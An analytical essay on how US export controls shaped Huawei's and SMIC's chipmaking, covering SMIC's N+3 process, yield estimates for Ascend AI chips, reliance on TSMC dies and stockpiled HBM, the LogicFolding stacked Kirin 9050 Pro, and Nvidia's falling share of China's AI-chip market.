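Self-aligned patterning, a form of multipatterning, closes this gap with fewer exposures than one might expect. The foundry prints a set of temporary lines at a wide pitch and coats them with a thin film. It etches away the film everywhere except on the sides of each line, then dissolves the lines. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, doubling the number of lines and halving the pitch. The foundry uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below.

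One round of double patterning turns a pitch of 80 nanometres into 40, which is roughly its limit. For anything much finer, the foundry treats the new walls as temporary lines and repeats the procedure. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements suggest that SMIC does this in the Kirin 9030 for both the finest wires and the fins (the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors). The fins have a pitch of 32 nanometres, which fits a printed pitch of 128 nanometres divided by four.

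Each round adds coating, etching and cleaning steps. It also produces only parallel lines, so the foundry needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires. The extra work lowers both the yield and the number of wafers the same equipment can finish.

TSMC's comparable process, N6, needs only double patterning for its finest wires because it spaces them about 40 nanometres apart. It also uses some EUV. SMIC reaches a similar density by making several features smaller than TSMC does and by using more difficult manufacturing techniques, such as placing some electrical contacts directly above the working part of the transistor to save space.

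This is also why comparing SMIC's wire spacing with Intel's is misleading. SMIC's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest laptop chips, which have a 36-nanometre pitch. But Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, which leaves more room at the front, so it doesn't need to pack the remaining wires as tightly. Ahmad and Wagner use the comparison in their headline, then call it cherry-picked.

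### What N+3 is equivalent to

Sources disagree about whether to call N+3 a 7-, 6- or 5-nanometre process. SMIC had not published a roadmap that settled the matter, so people had to guess until someone took a chip apart. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), from a Canadian firm that specialises in teardowns, describes it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, well short of the 5-nanometre processes at TSMC and Samsung. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* compares it to improved 7-nanometre processes such as TSMC's N7. Ahmad and Wagner call it third-generation 7-nanometre but match it to TSMC's N6. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls it a 7-nanometre node in one place and 5–7 nanometre class in another.

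They are mostly describing the same thing with different labels. Density is a better guide, and here are Ahmad and Wagner's figures, except that the one for N+2 is a rough calculation from the cell dimensions they give:

| SMIC process | Huawei phone chips | Million transistors per mm² | Closest foreign process |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | Kirin 9000s, 9010, 9020 (from 2023) | about 93 | TSMC N7 |
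| N+3 | Kirin 9030 (2025) | 113 | TSMC N6 (108) |
| N+4 | None yet | 138 (projected) | TSMC N5 |
| N+5 | None yet | 164 (projected) | A less dense version of Intel 18A |

SMIC made real progress without EUV, making its process about a fifth denser in two years. But the table also shows that TSMC's N5, which it used to make Huawei's Kirin 9000 in 2020, is denser than N+3, at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. In manufacturing terms, Huawei's best phone chip of 2025 was still behind its own chip of five years earlier.

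A chip's performance also depends on more than its density. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs roughly like an Android flagship from three years earlier but is less efficient. Ahmad and Wagner found that the low-power core in Apple's current chips does 20% more work on one test than Huawei's fastest core, while drawing 1 watt to the Huawei core's 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

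N+4 will probably be harder to reach than N+3 was. SMIC would have to shrink two more layers of wiring past the limit of double patterning, or give up some flexibility in how it routes them. Each change looks possible on its own, but the difficulties add up. N+5 would need a new way of wiring the chip from the back.

Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, because the government told it to. This supports Xu's claim about the wider industry more directly than anything Huawei has done for its own phones, although a licence doesn't guarantee that Hua Hong will get good yields.

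### Why AI chips are harder than phone chips

A process that is good enough for phones may still be poor for AI chips, because AI chips are much bigger. The simplest formula for yield shows why:

yield = exp(−D × A)

Here D is the defect density (the average number of fatal defects per square millimetre) and A is the area of the die, the piece of silicon that the foundry cuts from the wafer. Multiplying them gives the average number of fatal defects per die. If defects land at random, the exponential gives the chance that a die has none.

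Epoch AI uses the Kirin 9020, whose die measures 137 mm², as an example. If 70% of these dies work, the defect density D satisfies D × 137 = −ln(0.70) = 0.357, so D is about 0.0026 defects per mm². An 800 mm² die, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, would have 0.0026 × 800 = 2.08 defects on average and a yield of exp(−2.08), or about 12%.

The same defect density gives these results for Huawei's actual AI chips. The last column assumes a standard 300-millimetre wafer and ignores the incomplete dies around its edge.

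| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% | about 360 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% | about 62 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% | about 19 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 12% | about 11 |

The 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, has two of the 665 mm² dies in one package. Its successor, the 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. On these assumptions, a wafer provides enough working dies for about 31 of the newer chips but only nine of the older ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, which has far better yields, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

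The 70% is an assumption, and nobody outside SMIC seems to know the real figure. The formula also tends to underestimate how many big dies are usable. Real defects often cluster, so they ruin fewer dies than evenly scattered ones would, and an AI chip has many identical cores, so a designer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. Even after any reasonable correction, though, SMIC gets far fewer good AI dies than phone dies out of a wafer. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, say that this is why SMIC was giving only a fairly small share of its advanced capacity to AI chips.

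Huawei gave up some performance to keep making chips without TSMC. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that Huawei's own roadmap lists lower total processing performance for the 950 than for the 910C. He suspects that SMIC was struggling to make good AI chips in quantity. But Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip. Both can be right, because the 950 can use shorter number formats that the 910C doesn't support directly, and a lot of AI software now uses them.

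TechInsights is more pessimistic in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026). It argues that yields on N+3 will be too low for data-centre chips to be commercially viable, and that China might carry on out of national pride. Yet Epoch AI reports that Huawei is using N+3 for the 950 and had one version in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The smaller dies may have made that possible. Huawei would also quite likely accept a 35% yield that TSMC would find too costly, because Huawei can't buy a better chip and its customers have few alternatives.

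### What was inside the Ascend 910C

In October 2025, TechInsights opened several samples of the 910C, which many people were treating as China's answer to Nvidia, and found that Taiwan's TSMC had made the processor dies. The memory in these samples was an older type of HBM from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the results.

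A few samples can't show what the whole production run contained, but estimates of what Huawei had obtained support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies and say that the supply violated US export controls. McGuire gives a similar figure of nearly three million over 2023 and 2024.

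In principle, the TSMC dies could have supplied every Ascend chip Huawei made in 2024 and 2025, provided that nearly all the dies worked. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them the single-die 910B, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs with two dies each. Together, these chips would contain roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If Huawei lost one chip in five during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, it would have needed up to 2.8 million dies.

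Analysts disagree about how many Ascend dies SMIC made. Patel and colleagues think it was making them in large numbers by 2025, more than Huawei could use, and that the real shortage was memory. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few of the dies for the 910B and 910C, and possibly none. The teardown fits McGuire's view a little better, but Huawei could also have been using its TSMC stock first while SMIC's dies piled up.

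The evidence on memory is clearer. Chinese companies built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US rule of December 2024 took effect. Patel and colleagues put the total at 13 million and say that 11.4 million came directly from Samsung, including about 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks for its 128 gigabytes of memory, so 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI gives a range of one to two million chips, but this isn't an independent estimate because it starts from the same total of 13 million stacks.

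China still made very little HBM in 2025, so nearly all the HBM in that year's Ascend chips must have been foreign. Some of it was probably smuggled after the rule took effect. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled amount from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and warns that the estimate is highly speculative.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 also vary widely. The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000, and Patel and colleagues said 805,000 for Huawei alone. The disagreement hardly affects the question of whether Huawei relied on foreign parts, because if the lower numbers are right, its stockpiles of dies and memory were even larger relative to what it made.

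### How far "self-reliance" describes 2023 to 2025

HiSilicon designed Huawei's phone processors and SMIC made them in China, and neither company could use TSMC instead. Huawei sold almost none of its own phone chips in 2022. Within two years it was selling millions again, though at a lower standard than before.

Huawei still relied partly on foreign equipment and memory. SMIC made the chips on imported machines. In 2020 it bought more American, European and Japanese equipment than it needed that year, along with over a year's supply of parts that wear out, according to Nikkei Asia. Patel and colleagues note that one of ASML's older DUV models, which China could still import in 2025, is capable of 7-nanometre work. Some of the memory in Huawei's phones was also foreign. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro, of a type recent enough that it was unlikely to be old stock.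 The more expensive version they bought came with memory from either Samsung or the Chinese company CXMT.

Huawei's own claims are often narrower than they sound. Amir (2026), in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*, reports that in September 2026 the company said its new Kirin chip contained no US-made components, and points out that it had already declared its phones free of American parts in 2019. Such claims could be true of a phone with Korean memory or a processor that SMIC made with Dutch machines. Before the Mate 90 phones launched two weeks later, Richard Yu, Huawei's head of consumer products, acknowledged that the company still faced constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, reports that the top model has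 a chip with stacked logic layers, but the basic one still uses the Kirin 9030.

Huawei was not self-reliant in AI chips during these years. It designed and sold the Ascend 910C, but relied on TSMC dies and Korean memory that it could not expect to replace once they ran out. Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. Because so much of the supply chain was foreign, these chips are not good evidence that US restrictions had built up a Chinese one.

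On a more generous view, the stockpiles bought Huawei time, as the Tiangang chips had for base stations in 2020. While Huawei was using up TSMC's dies, SMIC could improve its yields on phone chips, and Huawei could keep its AI customers and get their software running on Ascend. If SMIC's dies now take over, the foreign parts will have kept Huawei going until a domestic industry could supply it. The restrictions would deserve some credit for pushing Huawei toward domestic suppliers, as would the gaps that let it obtain foreign parts in the meantime.

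By 2026 this had started to happen. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer Ascend chips the following year because it lacked HBM. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make about 1.5 million in 2026, nearly double the year before. The increase is largely due to a forced redesign of the sort Xu described, in which Huawei built one version of the 950 around a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can supply. About 510,000 of the chips would still use foreign HBM, mostly from the old stockpile and from memory smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of 2026, which would make 2027 the first year Huawei has to make AI chips without that stockpile.

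## Tau scaling and LogicFolding, the design Xu was asked about

LogicFolding, the method that prompted Xu's thanks, is a more ambitious response to the restrictions than the slower memory Huawei reluctantly put in the Ascend 950. It spreads one circuit over two layers of silicon to get more out of SMIC's existing processes. Huawei began selling a phone chip built this way in September 2026, so we can check some of its claims from May against a product.

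### Tau at four levels

He Tingbo presented the idea on 25 May at a circuits conference in Shanghai run by the engineering association IEEE, and set it out the same day in a paper, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026). She argues that shrinking transistors was always a way to save time, because smaller transistors switch faster and signals travel shorter distances between them. She concludes that engineers should cut delays directly and treat shrinking as one method among several.

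Tau (τ) is the usual symbol for a time constant. In a simple circuit,

τ = R × C

where R is the resistance of the wire and C is its capacitance, the amount of charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt. After one time constant, the voltage has gone about 63% of the way to its new level. A wire with high resistance is like a narrow pipe and one with high capacitance is like a big tank, so either makes the signal slower.

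Huawei (2026) applies tau at four levels in its announcement of the keynote, and the paper explains what it means at each:

| Level | What tau measures | How Huawei tries to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Time to switch on or off | Less resistance and capacitance in the transistor and nearby wires |
| Circuit | Time for a signal to cross a circuit | Shorter wires, through LogicFolding |
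| Chip | Time to compute and to fetch data | Designing software, architecture and silicon together |
| System | Time for chips to exchange messages | UnifiedBus, one communication protocol in place of several |

Only the first two rows are about resistance times capacitance. Messages between AI chips are slow largely because they pass through several protocols, and Huawei says UnifiedBus cuts the time to reach another chip's memory from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds. That would be very useful, but calling the delay "tau" doesn't explain how to reduce it. The paper defines total tau as a function of the four levels but never specifies the function.

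Huawei calls the principle a law, by analogy with Moore's. In the paper, each generation's tau equals the previous generation's divided by a factor α. Huawei puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving systems and up to 10 for AI. Because α varies so much by product, the principle is closer to a planning target than to a law.

Huawei also uses the name "tau scaling" broadly. It says all 381 chips it has mass-produced since 2020 are based on tau scaling, although the first folded chip came out only this autumn. Chu reports that every phone in the Mate 90 series has a tau chip, including the basic model, whose Kirin 9030 is an ordinary flat chip that Huawei released before it announced the law. LogicFolding is a much more specific claim, so it is a better test of what the pressure produced.

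### Why folding makes a circuit faster

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. In each step, signals leave one set of storage elements, pass through a series of logic gates and must reach the next set before the clock ticks again. The slowest route, called the critical path, limits how fast the clock can run. Signals spend part of their travel time in the gates and part in the wires between them.

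Doubling the length of a wire doubles both its resistance and its capacitance, so its delay goes up four times. For a wire of length L, with resistance r and capacitance c per unit of length,

delay ∝ (r × L) × (c × L) = r × c × L²

If a square block of circuitry with sides of length s is split evenly between two layers, each half has an area of s²/2, so its sides are s/√2, or about 0.71s. Wires that used to cross the whole block are about 29% shorter, and their delay falls by about half (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The vertical hop between layers is short enough to ignore in this estimate. Huawei reports that folding shortened the wires in a representative processor core by about 30%, which is close to the estimate.

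The real gain is smaller because engineers break up long wires with buffers, which are small circuits that strengthen the signal. If buffers divide a wire into four equal pieces, each piece has a sixteenth of the original delay, and the four together have a quarter of it, plus the time the buffers take. With well-spaced buffers, delay grows roughly in proportion to length instead of its square, so a wire that is 29% shorter has about 29% less delay.

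Folding also doesn't reduce the time spent in the gates. If wires account for 40% of the time on the critical path, folding saves 0.40 × 0.29, or about 12% of the total, and the clock can run about 13% faster. Huawei reports a gain of nearly 13%, but the 40% is only an illustration. According to the paper, a new way of adjusting the clock signal after manufacture separately improves performance by more than 5%, so folding probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

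Shorter wires need fewer buffers, which saves space and power. Huawei says it removed more than half of the clock buffers in that core. Folding can help on-chip memory even more. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines "τ Scaling" vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026), Huawei attributes over 70% of the delay in a one-megabit memory block to wiring and communication, and says folding let such memory run more than 40% faster.

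### Joining the two layers

A folded circuit needs a huge number of connections between its layers. Manufacturers have usually connected stacked memory chips with tiny balls of solder called microbumps. At a typical spacing of 40 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), about 600 fit in a square millimetre, which is far too few to split a processor core across layers.

Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The manufacturer sets small copper pads into the insulating surface of each wafer, polishes both wafers extremely flat, presses them face to face and heats them until the pads fuse. Huawei reports a pad spacing of 1.5 micrometres in its 2026 chip, which allows about 440,000 connections per square millimetre. The wafers have to line up to within half a micrometre.

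This spacing matters because the top wires on each layer are only about 0.72 micrometres apart. If the bonds are much further apart than the wires, signals have to travel sideways to reach one, and the design shortens their path less than intended. The paper recommends a ratio of bond spacing to wire spacing below 3, and ideally about 1. The 2026 chip's ratio is 1.5/0.72, or roughly 2.1.

Power and signals from outside the chip pass through the lower layer in through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical copper columns. Each TSV needs some empty space around it and adds a little resistance and capacitance. Folding is therefore worthwhile only where it cuts wire delay by more than the vertical connections add.

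Companies have sold stacked chips for years, but they usually stack finished parts with separate jobs. AMD's 3D V-Cache, for example, puts extra cache, the small fast memory that a processor uses most, on a separate die. Engineers can design these parts separately once they agree on the connections. In a fully folded circuit, a gate's nearest neighbour may be on the other layer, so the design software has to arrange both layers at once. It also has to allow for slight differences between the two wafers. He Tingbo calls better software the most important investment for the next decade, and says Huawei has only preliminary tools of its own.

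### What the 2026 Kirin delivered

Huawei launched the chip on 7 September as the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a phone that folds in three. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) gives some of the company's figures, and others come from the paper and its July update. The baseline for comparison is the previous flagship chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro.

| Measure | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro | Change |
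|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² of chip footprint | 155 million | 238 million | +54% |
| Top clock speed | 2.75 GHz | 3.1 GHz | +13% |
| Main processor core: power at equal performance | – | – | −41% |
| Graphics: power at equal performance | – | – | −58% |
| AI unit: power at equal performance | – | – | −66% |

Huawei gives the density gain as 55%, although its own numbers work out at 53.5%. It gets this gain by adding up the transistors in both layers and dividing by the area of only one. If the area of both layers is counted, density fell from 155 million transistors per square millimetre to 119 million.

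The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to this method, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. By the same method, AMD's stacked MI450X would score 460 million, already above Huawei's 2031 target of 400 million. The starting figure of 155 million is also high. Ahmad and Wagner put the process behind the 9030 Pro at 113 million, probably because Huawei's formula assumes perfectly packed circuitry. The paper says Huawei's designs fill 68% of the area, which would bring 155 million down to about 105 million.

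The power figure also needs care. In May the paper reported a 41% improvement in efficiency, which would mean 29% less power for the same work. According to Deng (2026), in *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*, the core in the July update uses 41% less power, a considerably better result.

Other numbers in the update support the second version. A circuit with shorter wires is faster at any given voltage, so engineers can lower the voltage until it runs at its original speed. Huawei went from 1.1 volts to 0.9. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, and (0.9/1.1)² is 0.67, so the lower voltage alone saves about 33%. Lower capacitance in the wires could plausibly account for the rest of the saving. The core uses 59% of its former power in 62.5% of its former area, so power per unit of area falls by 5.6%, exactly what Huawei reports.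 These figures all come from Huawei, but they are consistent with each other.

That 5.6% applies only at equal performance. At its top speed, the core would use more power in a smaller space, and heat from one layer may have to pass through the other to escape. Three days before the launch, He Tingbo published another paper, mostly about heat and power.

The hardware-testing channel Geekerwan has since had a laboratory slice open the chip, and Bùi reports the findings in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The upper die does the computing and appears to use SMIC's N+3 process. The lower die holds cache, external connections and clock circuits, and appears to use the older N+2. About 80,000 TSVs connect the chip to its base, and the space around them takes up 8% of the lower die. Each die measures 120.65 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050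 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese report on photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights.

Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, questions how much Huawei has really folded, because the lower die is mostly cache and external connections. In Bùi's account, which is more favourable to Huawei, each major block spans both dies, and in the fastest core the caches sit directly beneath the units that load and store data. This arrangement counts as LogicFolding under Huawei's definition, which covers memory circuits.

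But most of the gates that do the calculating seem to be on one layer, as in an ordinary chip. The first product looks more like a much finer version of V-Cache than like the general method in the paper, in which engineers divide the gates of a critical path between layers. He Tingbo described the 2026 design as deliberately conservative, with folding only along selected paths.

The evidence that the chip is good is stronger than the evidence that it is fully folded. Huawei's launch figures, in TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026), show gains of 24% in single-core performance and 52% in multi-core. The comparison is with a predecessor phone that used the 2024 Kirin 9020, so the gains cover two generations of chip. The research firm Bernstein estimates, according to IT之家, that Huawei's phone chips are now about three years behind Apple's, compared with four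 for the previous generation. If so, Huawei made about two years' progress in one. A Chinese analyst whom Li and Ma quote says Apple still leads on single-core performance.

He Tingbo writes that the clock speed "returns" to 3.1 GHz. The Kirin 9000, which TSMC made for Huawei in 2020, ran at about that speed.

### From phone chips to AI chips

Huawei doesn't plan to fold an AI chip until about 2030, and yield is one reason. If a stack works only when both dies work, its yield is the single-die yield multiplied by itself. These figures use the same assumption as before, that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work:

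| Die | Area (mm²) | One die works | Both dies in a pair work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 121 | 73% | 53% |
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% | 12% |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 12% | 1–2% |

Epoch AI uses the second and fourth rows to show why Huawei is starting with phones. About half the small pairs work, but hardly any of the large ones do.

Folding isn't quite as bad for yield as the table suggests. Multiplying exp(−D × A) by itself gives exp(−2 × D × A), the yield of one flat die with twice the area. So if Huawei folds a 137 mm² design into two 68.5 mm² halves, the formula still gives 70%. The yield in the last row is so low because all 1,600 mm² of silicon has to work, and that is far more than a lithography machine can print as one die.

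A more serious problem is that Huawei bonds whole wafers, so it can't discard bad dies before bonding. The Ascend 950 already has two 400 mm² dies, but they sit side by side, and Huawei can pair the ones that pass testing. If it bonded whole wafers of these dies instead, only 12% of pairs would work, and it would get about a third as many chips from the same silicon. Spare circuits and switching off faulty cores would improve both figures.

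The paper gives a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy", but this seems to refer to the connections between layers, not the dies. It puts the TSV failure rate below 100 per million and says Huawei can repair 99.9% of failures. A chip with 80,000 TSVs would have up to eight failures on average, but fewer than one chip in a hundred would have one that Huawei couldn't repair. Without the redundancy, almost every chip could be faulty.

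Nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers appears to know the yield of the finished stack. IT之家 reports a commentator's view that it is probably low, based on Huawei putting the chip only in its top models. That is weak evidence, since phone makers often keep their best chip for expensive phones regardless of yield.

Heat is also easier to handle in a phone, because a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip draws hundreds, according to Epoch AI. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones, so it gets plenty of practice bonding phone chips before it has to bond something as big as an Ascend.

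Supplying data is a further difficulty. In today's AI chips, memory sits around the edge of the processor, so doubling the length of the processor's sides quadruples the area for computing but only doubles the edge through which data enters. Stacking more logic on the same footprint makes this worse because it adds computing but no edge. Huawei's answer is to bond memory directly onto the face of the processor, so that the connections also grow with area. This would require suitable memory as well as good bonding.

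Huawei's roadmap from here is:

| Year | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Kirin at 3.39 GHz |
| 2028 | Kirin at 3.71 GHz |
| 2029 | Kirin at 4 GHz |
| About 2030 | Ascend 990, the first folded AI chip |
| 2031 | Density "equivalent" to a 1.4-nanometre process |

The next step, the 2027 Kirin, looks fairly safe. Huawei already had working silicon for it in May, and tests have so far gone as expected, according to an October report from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*

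The 2031 target is much less certain. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's planned density rises by only about 5% a year until 2030, when it reaches 292 million transistors per square millimetre, and then jumps to 400 million in a single year. Two completely full layers of today's circuitry would give about 310 million by Huawei's count, so the last step needs a third layer, denser circuitry or both. He Tingbo's paper gives 2031 as the date for 400 million in one place, but elsewhere describes density as rising towards that level between 2026 and 2035.

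Epoch AI expects that even if Huawei reaches that density, its chip will be less power-efficient, have a lower yield and cost more than a true 1.4-nanometre chip. Huawei, however, claims that LogicFolding will make chips 30% cheaper, according to Wccftech. That could be true compared with a denser process, for which SMIC would need extra multipatterning, but it is harder to believe compared with last year's chip, because the new one needs two dies and a bonding step.

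### How much of this is new

In TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, Dan Hutcheson, the firm's vice chair, argues that Huawei has "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding". He points to earlier work on stacked logic by IBM and the Belgian research centre imec. He says such ideas have been around for five decades but saw little adoption because of cost and heat.

The problem tau scaling addresses is also old. In *Self-Timed VLSI Systems*, Seitz told an early chip-design conference at Caltech that thinner wires have more resistance, and that the resulting delay was the physical change that most affected how engineers should design large chips.

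Huawei's paper has a partial answer. Ordinary packaging joins separate blocks, while LogicFolding divides circuits at the level of individual cells (small groups of transistors that act as one gate or storage element), so that both layers work as a single circuit. This is harder to engineer. But it defends the plan better than it defends the Kirin 9050 Pro, because most of what Huawei moved to the lower die is the sort of thing AMD had already moved. Hutcheson's criticism seems right about the ideas. Still, cost and heat had kept those ideas out of mass-market phones, and selling a phone that uses them is an achievement even if Huawei invented little of the theory.

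Other companies may see some value in the work. Downing cites a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license patents behind LogicFolding. Qualcomm can order from TSMC, so it doesn't need a way round the restrictions. But phone-chip companies also sign patent licences to avoid lawsuits, so the deal doesn't prove that Qualcomm plans to fold its own chips.

### Did the pressure produce it?

This is the strongest case for Xu's claim because it is the one Xu was talking about. He Tingbo has said that Huawei might not have taken this path if it had had EUV machines. The timing also fits. Her paper says that after Huawei lost access to the leading processes in 2020, its engineers had to find a way to keep improving a phone chip while the process stayed the same. They developed LogicFolding to do this.

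She has also said that Moore's law would stall for everyone, which weakens the claim. If the whole industry has to find alternatives to shrinking, then Huawei would have needed something like LogicFolding eventually, and the restrictions only made it start sooner. AMD, which the US never cut off, already stacks chips, and Nvidia, also never cut off, reportedly plans to stack logic in its AI chips in 2028, two years before Huawei. The pressure probably explains why Huawei did this in a phone in 2026, but it doesn't explain well why companies stack chips at all.

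It is also not clear that Huawei ended up with a better chip. By one measure, SMIC's N+3 process has 113 million transistors per square millimetre and N+2 has about 93 million, so one full layer of each would total about 206 million. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P process at about 224 million in a single layer. With access to TSMC, Huawei could have fit more transistors in the same area without folding, and it could still have added folding later.

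The restrictions also influenced the choice of method through what they left out. Huawei can't import EUV machines, but it can still import many of the tools for stacking, as Epoch AI's survey shows:

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Partly (Lam's tools are) |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
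| Thinning wafers | Disco, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

EV Group, an Austrian company, makes the kind of machine that LogicFolding depends on most. Epoch AI thinks access to such tools probably helped persuade Huawei that the method was practical.

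Sources disagree about the fifth row. B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University whom TechSoda quotes, says Huawei chose to bond whole wafers because the US, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control the machines that bond single dies. But China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. That fits Epoch AI's version better, although Besi also sells other packaging equipment. This matters for AI chips because bonding single dies would let Huawei test them before bonding and avoid much of the yield loss.

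Epoch AI also argues that the controlled steps will mainly be a problem when Huawei moves to three or more layers. The teardown suggests they matter already, since making even a two-layer chip requires etching and filling 80,000 TSVs. Huawei's partners must have already had suitable machines, found a way to buy them, or used Chinese ones.

Chinese toolmakers are trying to supply them. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. Yang says Naura and another Chinese company, Piotech, can supply tools for bonding at the 1.5-micrometre spacing Huawei uses, with help from a state investment fund. If Huawei's partners buy those machines, LogicFolding will have helped the wider supply chain Xu was talking about, as well as Huawei's phones.

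## How a closed market gave Chinese suppliers customers

A new chip company needs customers as much as it needs engineers. Before the US restrictions, Chinese AI developers could order from Nvidia, so they had little to gain from taking a risk on a newcomer. The controls took away the better option, and the resulting sales gave local chipmakers the extra research money that Tom's Hardware pointed to.

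### How a weak product improves

Customers bring a chipmaker revenue and report problems with its products. A customer running its own software on thousands of processors will find faults that the chipmaker's laboratory tests missed. The economist Nathan Rosenberg called this learning by using. Factories have a related process, learning by doing, in which engineers work out what causes defects by making the same product repeatedly.

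Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this for seven generations of memory chips. They found that costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's total output doubled. As a formula,

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−0.32)

where C(n) is the cost of the nth chip and 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. A newcomer that goes from 100,000 chips to 800,000 has doubled its total three times, so its costs fall by nearly half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A company that has already made 10 million would have to make another 70 million to gain as much. A captive market can therefore help a newcomer a lot at first.

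But only the firm that does the work gains the experience. When Huawei sold Ascend chips with TSMC dies inside, its customers helped it find faults in the software, but SMIC learned nothing about yield from those sales. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chip usually helped little with the next, so a protected firm has to keep getting orders as the technology advances.

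Protection can also keep a bad product on sale. John Stuart Mill accepted temporary protection for a new industry only if the industry would eventually manage without it. Another economist, Charles Bastable, added that the later gains must outweigh the cost in the meantime. Brazil reserved its small-computer market for local makers from 1984 to 1992. *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995) reports that their machines improved quickly but stayed behind those on sale abroad.

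Whether a closed market helps local suppliers depends partly on the product, which has to be good enough that customers don't find a way round the ban. Customers also need a choice of local suppliers, since a protected monopolist can ignore complaints. The suppliers have to be able to make more when orders arrive. And the faults have to be ones that engineers can fix once they know about them, such as crashes in Huawei's software, rather than ones caused by SMIC's lack of EUV machines.

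### Nvidia's share of the market

Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). He put the share at 50% in May 2025 (Blablová and Rahman, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, 2025) and at zero a year later (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*).

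The market research firm IDC counts the chips that suppliers ship and gets a much higher figure for Nvidia. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's numbers for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026. Where IDC published only a share or a count, the other is a rough calculation, marked with a ~.

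| Supplier | Chips, 2025 | Share | Chips, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | ~20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | ~7% | ~140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | ~3% | ~100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | ~3% | ~80,000 | 4% |
| Whole market | about 4 million | 100% | ~2 million | 100% |

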